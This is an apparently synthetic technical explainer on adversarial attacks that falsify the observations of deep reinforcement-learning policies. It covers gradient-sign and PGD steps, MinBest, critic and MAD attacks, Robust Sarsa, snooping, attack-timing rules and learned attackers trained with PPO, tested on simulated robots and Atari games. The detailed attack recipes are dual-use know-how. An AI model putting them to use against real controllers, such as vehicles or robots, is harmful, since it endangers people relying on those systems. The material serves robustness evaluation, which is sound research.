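# Reinforcement-learned attackers and heuristic gradient attacks on the observations of deep RL policies

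## What does an observation attack change, and how is its damage measured?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have trained such networks to play video games, control simulated robots and drive simulated cars.

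Like image classifiers, these networks can produce a completely different output after a change to the input that a person would not notice. Huang and colleagues gave the first systematic demonstration of this in 2017, according to *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark library for the field. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) changed each pixel of the game Pong by at most one part in 255. A network that had been winning every game 21–0 then lost every game 0–21.

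An attack of this kind is an observation attack. It falsifies what a trained network receives and leaves everything else alone.

### A walking robot

Walker2d is a simulated two-legged robot whose task is to walk forward. Its *state* is the position of its body, the angles of its joints, and how fast each of these is changing. The network receives an *observation* of that state, which consists of 17 numbers according to the *Walker2D* page of Gym, a widely used collection of test tasks since succeeded by Gymnasium. The network then outputs an *action*, here six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the joints. A physics simulator computes the next state from the current state and the action, following rules called the *dynamics*.

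After each step the robot receives a *reward*, mainly for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode lasts 1,000 steps by default, according to Gymnasium's documentation. It ends early if the robot falls, for instance if its torso tilts more than one radian (about 57 degrees) in either direction.

The *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a small neural network. The *return* is the total reward the robot collects in an episode. Two further quantities look ahead from a given moment:

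- The *value function* V(s) is the return the policy can expect from state s onwards.
- The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a now and follows its usual policy afterwards.

Suppose the robot is leaning forward in mid-stride. Swinging the free leg through might have a Q-value of 2,000, and locking the knee a Q-value of 150, because the robot will fall if it locks its knee here. If the policy always swings the leg, V(s) is also 2,000.

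In training, a *discount factor* γ usually reduces the weight of later rewards, so V(s) is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … starting from s. With the common choice γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one. The returns in published attack results are undiscounted totals.

### What the attacker touches

The parameters of the policy under attack, the *victim*, stay fixed throughout, unlike in attacks that tamper with training. At each step, the attacker reads the true state s and gives the victim a falsified version, ν(s). The victim picks its action from π(· | ν(s)), but the next state depends on that action and the true s.

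Zhang and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a car that navigates by GPS. If the reading is wrong, the car may turn left into a wall, even though the error itself changed neither the car's position nor the wall's. Attacks that change a robot's mass or push it alter the dynamics instead, and belong to a separate branch of research.

The attack therefore causes harm only by making the victim choose bad actions. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) formally describe a fixed victim with a fixed attacker as equivalent to a different policy acting in an unaltered world. The attacker can only induce actions that the victim would choose for some observation within the attacker's reach. If the walker's network outputs nearly the same torques for every such observation, the attacker has little scope to cause harm.

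A toy example in the appendix to Zhang and colleagues (2020) shows how much damage an observation attack can do in principle. The environment has three states and two actions, and in each state one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. The best policy always picks the rewarded action, which gives it a value of 100 with γ = 0.99. An attacker that can present any state as any other can reduce this value to 0 by showing the first state as the second and the other two as the first, because the policy then chooses the wrong action every time. Immunity is easy to achieve if poor performance is acceptable, since a policy that flips a coin in every state ignores its observations and has a value of 50 with or without an attack.

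Errors also accumulate. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with supervised learning, where misclassifying one image does not affect the next. A bad torque at step 200 leaves the walker tilted at step 201, and if it falls at step 210, it loses the reward it would have earned in the remaining 790 steps.

### The budget

The problem would be trivial if the attacker could show the victim any observation, so researchers set a *budget*, ε, that limits how much the attacker can change each coordinate of the observation at each step. Formally, |ν(s)ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i. This is called an ℓ∞ constraint because the ℓ∞ norm of a vector is the largest absolute value among its entries.

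Under this constraint, the attacker can move all 17 of the walker's readings by the full ε at each of the 1,000 steps. There is no cap on the total change over an episode.

The meaning of a given ε depends on the scale of the observation. A robot's raw readings mix radians with metres per second, so experimenters first normalise them. For one family of continuous-control victims, the 2020 appendix describes dividing each reading by its standard deviation, measured while an ordinary policy runs without attack. On that scale, an ε of 0.15 lets the attacker change each reading by up to 15% of its standard deviation. If the robot's forward speed had a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, the attacker could shift the reported speed by up to 0.15 metres per second.

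In games, the observation is an image whose pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An ordinary image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 allows a change of one brightness level. Some published budgets are far smaller, such as the ε = 0.0002 that Sun and colleagues use against one Pong victim, which is about a twentieth of a brightness level. Rounding the image back to whole levels would erase such a change, so the attacker must be able to alter the scaled values before they reach the network. That is a lot to assume of a real intruder, but it is reasonable for a laboratory stress test.

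### What the attacker knows

A *white-box* attacker has the victim's network and can compute its gradients, which measure how the output changes with each input coordinate. A *black-box* attacker can only run the victim and observe its behavior.

Sun and colleagues work mostly in the white-box setting. Their attacker knows the victim's policy and observes states, actions and rewards, but does not know the environment's dynamics and cannot alter them directly. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) train an attacker that needs no gradients from the victim.

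A black-box attacker cannot see inside the victim's network, but it still reads the true state, rewrites the victim's input at every step, and can practise against the victim over many episodes while seeing the reward. Many studies therefore compare a fixed rule that has full access to the victim's gradients with a trained attacker that has no access to them.

### The test beds and the victims

Most of the evidence comes from two families of tasks. The first is locomotion in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. These are its usual robots, with the budgets that Zhang and colleagues (2021) used:

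| Task | Readings in an observation | Budget ε (normalised) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 11 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 17 | 0.15 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 111 | 0.15 |

The policy's actions are continuous torques, six for HalfCheetah and eight for Ant. In older versions of Ant, the observation includes six force and torque readings for each of 14 body parts, according to Gym's documentation. The observation in the current version, Gymnasium's *Ant*, has 105 readings in total, so results on the older and current versions are not strictly comparable.

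The attack budgets have hardly changed in years. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses the same values as earlier work for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. This makes old and new results easier to compare.

The second family is Atari video games such as Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. The observation is made of pixels, and the policy picks from at most 18 joystick moves. An attacker has to choose a whole image at each step, compared with 111 numbers on Ant, and this difference matters a good deal when the attacker has to be trained.

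Three training algorithms supply most of the victims. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish methods that learn values from methods that learn a policy directly:

- **DQN** (deep Q-network) learns values. It estimates the Q-function and takes whichever action scores highest, which suits Atari's short list of moves.
- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) learns a policy directly, and discourages large changes from one update to the next. It is the standard victim on MuJoCo. It also learns a value function V, but no Q-function.
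- **A2C** (advantage actor-critic) likewise trains a policy with the help of a value function. It appears here as a second kind of Atari victim.

The missing Q-function is a practical nuisance for anyone attacking PPO or A2C, since some attacks need one to tell which action is worst.

### Drop and gap

The *clean return* is the victim's average return when nobody attacks it. The *attacked return* is its average return under a particular attack, so a lower value means a stronger attack. Both are averages because returns vary between episodes, often widely. Zhang et al. (2021) average over 50 episodes and Andam et al. over 1,000.

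Most of the argument depends on two differences between these figures. The *drop* is the clean return minus the attacked return, which measures the damage from one attack. The *gap* compares heuristic attacks, which choose each perturbation by a fixed rule, usually with the victim's gradients, to attackers trained by reinforcement learning to lower the return. It is the lowest attacked return among the heuristics minus the attacked return under the learned attacker.

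Here are two invented walkers, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained to resist perturbations:

| | Ordinary walker | Robust-trained walker |
|---|---|---|
| Clean return | 4,000 | 3,800 |
| Attacked return, best heuristic | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Attacked return, learned attacker | 900 | 1,200 |
| Drop under the best heuristic | 2,500 | 300 |
| Drop under the learned attacker | 3,100 | 2,600 |
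| Gap | 600 | 2,300 |

The learned attacker takes away more than two thirds of the second walker's return, although someone who ran only the heuristics would conclude that this walker had nearly solved the problem. The gap can also be negative, when training fails to produce an attacker as good as the fixed rule. Its size depends on how many attacks of each kind the experimenter tries, because adding heuristics can only shrink it and training more attackers can only widen it.

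Neither number is easy to compare between tasks. Returns in Pong run from −21 to 21, while an unattacked HalfCheetah can collect about 7,000. Zero is not always the minimum return either, because HalfCheetah rewards distance covered forwards, and a robot that runs backwards finishes below zero.

An attack can also make a policy less safe while barely lowering its return. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) tracked a separate cost for unsafe behaviour alongside the return. On a driving task, the largest attack lowered the return only from 256.5 to 246.7 but raised the average cost per episode from 0.01 to 11.93. Comparisons of heuristic and learned attackers nearly all use return, so they do not measure this kind of damage.

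### Surviving an attack

What one would really like to know is the *worst-case return*, the lowest that any attacker within the budget could achieve. Theory offers some help. Andam and colleagues, correcting a constant in an earlier result by Zhang and colleagues, prove that the worst-case drop in discounted return is at most

2R / (1 − γ)² × D,

where R is the largest reward possible in one step, and D measures how far the worst attacker shifts the victim's action probabilities, averaged over the states the victim normally visits (0 means no shift, 1 a complete one). If the actions do not change, there is no drop.

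The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000R, but no policy's discounted return can fall by more than 200R, so the bound is useful only when D is below 0.01.

In a few cases, it is possible to prove that small perturbations cannot change the victim's actions. For a Pong victim trained to be robust, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that no perturbation within 1/255 would have changed any action in their test episodes. On RoadRunner, the same method gave this guarantee for fewer than half the actions. For robots with continuous torques, they could bound how far an action moves, but not the resulting change in return.

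Elsewhere, the only evidence comes from attacks that have been run. Each attack gives an upper bound on the policy's worst-case return, but no lower bound. If an attack fails to reduce the return much, the policy may be robust or the attack may be weak, and the return alone can't distinguish the two. Researchers have often tested robust-trained policies with heuristic gradient attacks, and many of those policies kept most of their return. This leaves open whether they are robust or would fail under a stronger attack.

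## How do gradient, critical-step and action-preference attacks work?

A heuristic attack has an objective, a number the attacker tries to raise or lower at each step, and a method for finding a perturbation within the budget that does this. Most published heuristics follow gradients and differ mainly in their objective. Some also have a rule for choosing which steps to attack.

### The gradient sign step

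Take a toy walker with three readings and two actions. It swings its free leg forward if

m(s) = 2s₁ − s₂ + 0.5s₃

is positive, and locks its knee if not. In state s = (0.4, 0.5, −0.2), m is 0.2, so the leg swings. An attacker with a budget of ε = 0.1 wants m to be negative. Each reading contributes to m separately, so the attacker does best by moving every reading the full 0.1 in whichever direction lowers m. The victim receives (0.3, 0.6, −0.3), m falls to −0.15, and the knee locks.

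The gradient of m is (2, −1, 0.5), and the attacker used only the signs of its entries. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this the *fast gradient sign method*. To raise an objective J, the attacker computes

ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇J(s)),

where ŝ is the falsified observation. To lower J, the attacker subtracts the second term instead of adding it.

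No other perturbation within the budget does better if the objective is a weighted sum, as it is here. A neural network is not a weighted sum, so its gradient at s is only a guide to how its output changes near s.

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why tiny changes can be enough. In the toy example, m fell by 0.35, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the average size of the weights stays the same, this shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Atari victims typically receive four stacked images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so changes too small to see can add up to a large shift. Random noise mostly cancels out. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found that random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel made little difference to a Pong victim, while sign steps succeeded at a small fraction of that size.

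The iterated version takes several small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formula as

ŝₖ₊₁ = clip(ŝₖ + α · sign(∇J(ŝₖ))),

starting from ŝ₀ = s. The clip operation pulls back any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its true value. Researchers usually call this projected gradient descent (PGD) and cite *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which trained image classifiers on perturbed inputs.

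Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that the single sign step was designed for speed and that several smaller steps give better results. Their own method searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen output, and two of the timing attacks below use it.

### MinBest: make the preferred action less likely

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the sign step to policies. Let a* be the action that the victim prefers in the true state s. Their attack, now usually called MinBest, raises

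J(ŝ) = −log π(a* | ŝ),

which is the same as lowering the probability of a*. The attacker needs the victim's network, but no rewards, value function or knowledge of the environment.

Attacking a DQN victim requires an extra step. A tiny change to the observation almost never alters which action has the highest Q-value, so the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore convert the Q-values into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which makes each probability proportional to e^Q. They use these probabilities only to compute the perturbation, and the victim still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

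They attacked every step of four games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The victim policies were trained with DQN, A3C (a close relative of A2C) and TRPO (a forerunner of PPO). A budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, cut the return by half or more in many cases. DQN victims tended to be the most vulnerable. Each result is an average over ten episodes, but that is enough to detect effects this large.

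Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. This let the attacker change a few pixels by a lot, which did the most damage. In one Pong frame, the best perturbation added a fake ball below the real one.

MinBest's weakness is that it ignores which action replaces a*. Suppose the walker of the previous section can swing its leg (a Q-value of 2,000), take a shorter step (1,950) or lock its knee (150). MinBest meets its objective if the walker takes the shorter step, although this lowers the Q-value by only 50. Kos and Song note that the six actions in Pong have only three distinct effects, so an attack can replace one "up" action with another that has the same effect.

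Korkmaz derives that, for a DQN victim, J is roughly proportional to the difference between the Q-values of the victim's new preferred action and its old one. Both Q-values are calculated from the false observation ŝ, so they don't measure what the new action will do in the true state s.

Korkmaz (2020), in *Nesterov Momentum Adversarial Perturbations in the Deep Reinforcement Learning Domain*, kept this kind of objective and changed the search. The attacker maintains a velocity v, which accumulates the gradients of earlier iterations:

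vₖ₊₁ = μvₖ + g / ‖g‖₁, where g = ∇J(ŝₖ + μvₖ)

ŝₖ₊₁ = ŝₖ + α · vₖ₊₁ / ‖vₖ₊₁‖₂

Here μ sets how much of the old velocity is kept, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, and ‖v‖₂ is the ordinary length of v. Momentum keeps the search from zigzagging. As in Nesterov's method, the attacker takes the gradient at the point where momentum is about to carry the search. This lookahead is over possible observations at a single time step, not over future time steps.

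### The critic attack: aim for the worst action

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, made the same criticism of MinBest, that making the best action less likely need not make the worst one more likely. They defined the worst action, a_w, as the one with the lowest Q-value in the true state. Their attack lowers

J(ŝ) = −log π(a_w | ŝ),

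which makes a_w more likely. In the walker example, the target is now the locked knee.

Their attacker computes the gradient direction and tries many random distances along it, rather than taking a single sign step. It runs the victim's network on each perturbed observation to see which action would result, looks up that action's Q-value in the true state, and keeps the observation that gives the lowest value.

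On two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley, this attack did more damage than the attack of Huang and colleagues. A cruder version, which drew random perturbations and kept the one that led to the lowest Q-value, also did more damage. Some of the advantage must therefore come from checking the value of the resulting action rather than from the new gradient. Random search is also much easier on these tasks, where observations have four and two numbers respectively, than on observations of 28,224 pixels.

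With continuous torques, there is no list of actions from which to pick the worst. The attacker instead moves the observation step by step so that the resulting action has a lower and lower Q-value:

ŝₖ₊₁ = ŝₖ − η · ∇Q(s, π(ŝₖ)),

where η is the step size and a projection keeps ŝ within the budget. This is the version that Zhang and colleagues (2020) recommend. The original formula had ŝₖ in place of s, so it scored each action as if the false observation were true. They found the corrected version more successful.

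Unlike MinBest, the critic attack accounts for later rewards through the Q-value, but it assumes that the victim acts normally from the next step onwards. Suppose locking the knee reduces a walker's total reward by 300, while twisting its ankle reduces it by 200 but leaves the walker leaning. The critic attack would lock the knee. An attacker that can also falsify the next observation might reduce the reward further by twisting the ankle and then toppling the leaning walker.

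The attack also depends on an accurate Q-function, because the gradients of an inaccurate critic don't help the attacker. PPO victims have no Q-function, so Zhang and colleagues tested a substitute that lowers V(ŝ), the value of the state shown to the victim. This finds observations that look like bad situations, but they don't necessarily make the victim choose bad actions. For example, a walker that is falsely shown to be tipping forward might just take a cautious step.

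### MAD: change the action as much as possible

Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed two attacks that avoid the victim's own critic. The simpler one, *maximal action difference* (MAD), looks for the observation that changes the victim's behaviour most. Formally, it maximises

D_KL(π(· | s) ‖ π(· | ŝ)),

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

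A PPO victim on a robot task draws each torque from a bell curve. The network sets the centre of the curve, μᵢ, and its width, σᵢ, is the same in every state. The attacker then only has to maximise

Σᵢ (μᵢ(s) − μᵢ(ŝ))² / σᵢ².

Dividing by σᵢ² gives more weight to torques that the victim controls precisely. A shift of 0.2 counts for 4 if σᵢ is 0.1, but for 0.16 if σᵢ is 0.5.

An ordinary gradient step cannot start this search at ŝ = s, because the difference there is at its minimum of zero and so its gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to each gradient step, which moves the search off this point.

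MAD needs only the policy network, and it follows naturally from the previous section's bound on the loss of return. But a large shift in the action probabilities makes a large loss possible without guaranteeing it. The attack cannot distinguish a large, harmless change in torque from a smaller one that makes the robot fall. It is also an awkward test for victims trained with SA-PPO, a method for making policies robust, because SA-PPO penalises the same sum that MAD maximises.

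*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) describes another attack that needs only the policy. It maximises the cross-entropy, a measure related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the victim's action probabilities with and without the perturbation. If the victim's policy is optimal, this gives the same perturbations as an attack that uses the Q-function, but few trained networks are likely to be exactly optimal.

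### Robust Sarsa: train a new critic

The other attack by Zhang and colleagues, *Robust Sarsa* (RS), repairs the critic attack. The attacker runs the unattacked victim, records its states, actions and rewards, and trains a new Q-function on them. "Sarsa" is an established algorithm for this, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. The new network minimises

Σᵢ [rᵢ + γQ(sᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)]² + λ Σᵢ max [Q(sᵢ, â) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)]²,

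where the maximum runs over actions â close to aᵢ, and λ sets the weight of the second sum.

The first sum makes the Q-values consistent over time. If a step earns a reward of 4 and the next Q-value is 1,000, the current one should be 4 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 994. The second sum, the "robust" part, penalises the network if a slight change in the action, say 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, changes the Q-value sharply. Without this penalty, the attacker's gradients could reflect quirks of the fitted network instead of leading to actions that are really bad. The attacker then uses the trained network in the corrected critic attack.

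Robust Sarsa is the hardest of these attacks to classify. Like a learned attacker, it requires training on episodes with rewards, but the trained network only estimates the victim's future return. A fixed gradient rule still picks the perturbation. The episodes also come from an unattacked victim, so the Q-values, like those in the ordinary critic attack, are based on the assumption that the victim acts normally from the next step on.

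Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on PPO victims trained in the ordinary way. Humanoid is a simulated human figure with 376 readings. Each return is an average over 50 episodes:

| Task | ε | No attack | Random noise | Critic attack, using V | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
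| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, Robust Sarsa cut this victim's return by four fifths. Testing with only the critic attack and MAD would have made the victim seem robust. The critic attack did poorly, but it had to use V instead of Q, so its results don't show that Q-based attacks are weak in general. Robust Sarsa is itself Q-based, and it was the strongest of the four attacks on every task.

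### Snooping: borrow the gradients

All of these attacks use the victim's gradients, which a black-box attacker does not have. The attacker can instead compute gradients on another network, and the resulting perturbation may also work on the victim. Huang and colleagues tested this with other policies trained on the same game. The perturbations were less effective, especially when the other policy was trained with a different algorithm, but they still lowered the return considerably in most games.

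Training such a policy requires access to the game. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker can alter the victim's input but otherwise can only eavesdrop. The stand-in network depends on what the attacker can overhear:

- With observations alone, the attacker trains a network to predict the next frame.
- If it can also see rewards, it trains one to predict the victim's future return.
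- If it can see actions instead, it trains an imitator, which predicts the action the victim will take.

The attacker then takes a gradient sign step that raises the stand-in's prediction error. If the stand-in is an imitator, this is MinBest with the imitator's probabilities in place of the victim's.

The attacks targeted DQN and PPO policies on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest at every step. The imitator did about as much damage as a substitute agent trained in the game itself. The return predictor generally needed a larger budget to do as much damage, and the frame predictor was usually the weakest. On Breakout, the frame predictor roughly equalled the imitator, probably because everything in the game moves predictably, so predicting the next frame amounts to predicting the victim's move.

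Inkawhich and colleagues found that small random noise alone seriously harmed ordinary victims, so they retrained the victims to cope with noise before attacking them. The damage they report therefore comes from the direction of the perturbations, not simply from unfamiliar input. They also found that an iterated attack with momentum did no better than the single sign step. They attribute this to repeated steps tailoring the perturbation to the stand-in network, which makes it less effective against the victim.

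### Choosing when to attack

Attacking every step makes the attack easier to detect, and many of the perturbations achieve nothing. For example, in Pong, the paddle's movements hardly matter while the ball is far away. Ideally, an attacker limited to a fixed number of perturbations would choose the combination of steps that lowers the return most. An episode of L steps has 2^L combinations, which is too many to search, so researchers use rules of thumb to pick steps.

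Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attack only when the victim has a strong preference between actions. They measure this as

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s),

the gap between the probabilities of the most and least preferred actions, and attack if c(s) is at least a threshold β. If a victim gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, c is 0.88. If the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, c is 0.03. With β = 0.5, the attacker perturbs only the first observation. It uses Carlini and Wagner's method to steer the victim towards its least preferred action, which for a DQN is also the target of the critic attack.

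On average across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them. The perturbations changed each pixel by at most 0.007, or just under two brightness levels.

The rule requires discrete actions, so it does not apply to continuous torques. For DQN victims, it is also sensitive to the scale of the Q-values, which softmax turns into probabilities. If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, c is 0.46, but if the Q-values are 20 and 10, c is almost 1, although their ratio is the same. A threshold that works for one victim may therefore not work for another.

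Kos and Song use the value function instead, attacking only when V(s) exceeds a threshold, in order to interfere when the victim is close to scoring. They tested this on one game, Pong, with an A3C victim. About 120 perturbations per episode did far more damage than 125 placed on every tenth frame regardless of V(s). The similar counts suggest that the rule also attacked roughly a tenth of the frames. However, V(s) is also high when the victim will score whatever it does next, and perturbing those frames is wasted effort.

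Their paper also reports that an attack that computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame, and reused it for the frames in between, worked as well as one that recomputed it for every frame. This saves the attacker nine tenths of the gradient computations, but the attacker still has to alter every frame.

An attacker that can only eavesdrop has to estimate how much the agent's choice of action matters from what it observes. Inkawhich and colleagues predict the next frame for each possible action, estimate the return from each predicted frame, and attack if the estimates differ enough. This worked clearly better than attacking at random moments, but worse than applying Lin and colleagues' rule to a substitute agent trained in the game.

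### Attacks that plan ahead

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, predict the consequences of an attack before carrying it out. Their *critical-point attack* needs a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, which they trained on about 20 million frames. It also needs a measure of danger, T(s), which the attacker designs by hand for each task. At every step, the attacker:

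1. predicts the state M steps ahead if the victim acts normally;
2. goes through possible sequences of N forced actions, and for each one predicts the state M steps ahead, with the victim acting normally once the N actions are over;
3. attacks if a sequence changes T by more than a threshold Δ, using Carlini and Wagner's method to induce each action in it.

In the racing simulator TORCS, T is the car's distance from the centre of the track. The attacker considered 200 steering angles, forced one action (N = 1) and looked three steps ahead (M = 3). One false observation usually made the car crash or lose control. The method identified critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

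For Pong and Breakout, T combines the distance between the ball and the paddle with the probability that the ball will get past the paddle. Two false frames in a row were enough to make the paddle miss once, but a game of Pong continues until one side has 21 points, so the attacker has to repeat the attack to lower the return for the whole game.

Sun and colleagues also reran the action-preference rule of Lin and colleagues. To achieve the same effect, it had to attack 9.0% of the steps in Pong, 4.5% in Breakout and 20% in TORCS. This is less than the 25% average in the original paper but far more than one or two steps. In TORCS, the rule tended to attack on straight stretches, where the victim earns the most reward and so has strong preferences. The critical-point attack mostly targeted the approach to a corner, where the car is unstable.

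The critical-point attack looks only M steps ahead, so it would miss damage that takes 50 steps to develop unless T registered an early sign of it. Sun and colleagues tried using the reward as the danger measure and found that its predictions became inaccurate over longer horizons. The attack also depends on the attacker being able to induce any action it chooses. This may hold for an ordinary victim, but a robustly trained victim may not take the chosen action when the attacker's perturbation budget is tight.

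Lin and colleagues had already tried planning over much longer horizons. Their *enchanting attack* steers the victim towards a chosen target state. The attacker samples action sequences, uses a video-prediction model to estimate where each would lead, and picks the one that ends closest to the target. After inducing the victim to take the first action, it plans again from the new state. In three of five games, it reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. The targets were randomly generated states, so these results measure control over the victim, not lost return.

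*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* also uses a learned model of the dynamics to attack policies that control simulated robots. This attack did more damage than attacks without one on tasks including Walker and Humanoid.

### Objectives, access and foresight

The timing rules in this table determine only when to attack. Computing the perturbation requires a separate method, which usually uses the victim's gradients.

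| Attack or rule | Objective | Access needed | Looks beyond the current step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinBest, with or without momentum | Make the preferred action less likely | Victim's network | No |
| Critic attack | Induce the action with the lowest Q-value | Victim's network and a Q-function | In part: counts later rewards, but assumes no later attacks |
| MAD | Change the action probabilities as much as possible | Victim's network | No |
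| Robust Sarsa | Induce the action with the lowest value under a newly trained Q-function | Victim's network and recorded episodes with rewards | In part: counts later rewards, but assumes no later attacks |
| Snooping with an imitator | Make the imitator's preferred action less likely | Victim's observations and actions | No |
| Action-preference timing | Attack when the gap between the most and least preferred actions is large | Action probabilities or Q-values | Only through the Q-values, if the victim is a DQN |
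| Value-threshold timing | Attack when V(s) is high | Value function | In part: counts later rewards, but does not compare actions |
| Critical-point attack | Attack when forced actions would raise or lower a danger measure enough | Victim's network, a prediction model and a hand-made danger measure | Yes, but only two or three steps in the experiments |
| Enchanting attack | Bring the victim to a chosen state | Victim's network and a video-prediction model | Yes, as far as the predictions remain accurate |

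## How is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning?

Unlike the heuristics, a learned attacker trains against the victim for many episodes and adjusts its perturbations according to how much reward the victim collects. Because the victim's parameters stay fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the usual algorithms apply.

### The victim becomes part of the environment

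Once the attacker has replaced the true state s with a false observation ŝ, the victim picks an action, and the simulator works out the next state s′ and the reward. The attacker has no need to tell these two events apart. It can treat the victim and the simulator as one new environment, whose dynamics are

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a),

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the original environment moves from s to s′ after action a.

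Suppose a walker stays upright with probability 0.95 if it swings its leg and 0.2 if it locks its knee. It swings its leg with probability 0.9 when it observes the true state and 0.4 when it observes a certain false one, and otherwise locks its knee. If the attacker leaves the observation unchanged, the walker stays upright with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. If the attacker shows the false observation, this falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5.

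The attacker's reward at each step is the negative of the victim's reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* proves that the best policy in this new environment is the strongest possible attack on the victim within the budget. By standard theory, a strongest attack exists, and it can be a fixed rule that maps each true state to one false observation. The same rule gives the victim the lowest possible value from every starting state, so the attacker gains nothing by randomising or by changing its rule over time.

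The victim's value under this attack, Ṽ, satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [r + γṼ(s′)],

where the minimum runs over all ŝ within the budget and the second sum over all next states s′. The critic attack minimises a similar expression, but it scores the next state with the victim's ordinary value V, which assumes that the attack stops there. Here, Ṽ(s′) already includes the damage from later perturbations.

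If the environment has few states and the attacker knows the dynamics, it can solve this equation directly. It starts with any guess for Ṽ, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats until the values settle. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the time needed to find an optimal attack grows only polynomially with the size of the environment, and extends the construction to attackers that tamper with the victim's actions as well as its observations. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses the same construction with a different reward, so that the attacker maximises the cost of unsafe behaviour.

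The attacker cannot compute an exact solution for a walking robot, because the robot's sensor readings vary continuously and the attacker does not know the robot's dynamics. The attacker has to learn from experience instead.

### The direct learned attacker, step by step

Zhang and colleagues (2021) turned the theorem into a practical attack, which later papers call SA-RL. The attacker is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a probability distribution over perturbations Δ. For Walker2d, Δ is 17 numbers, one for each reading. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units, as does the victim's.

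Training repeats the following loop:

1. The attacker reads the true state s.
2. It draws a perturbation Δ from its network's output distribution. The randomness makes it try different perturbations in similar states.
3. It adds Δ to s and clips the result to the budget. With ε = 0.05, a proposed change of 0.08 becomes 0.05, while a change of −0.02 stays as it is.
4. The victim receives the clipped observation ŝ and picks an action a.
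5. The simulator carries out a from the true state s and returns the victim's reward r and the next state s′.
6. The attacker stores s, Δ, −r and s′, and continues from s′.
7. Once it has a full batch of steps, it updates its network with PPO, then collects a new batch with the updated network.

In the theorem, a huge penalty on any perturbation larger than the budget keeps the attacker within it. Clipping perturbations to the budget makes the penalty unnecessary, so the attacker does not have to learn the limit during training.

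PPO, the algorithm that trained the victims, now trains the attacker. A second network estimates how much reward the attacker can expect from each state. The *advantage* A of a perturbation measures how much better the attacker did afterwards than this estimate. PPO then adjusts the attacker's network to raise the average of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A],

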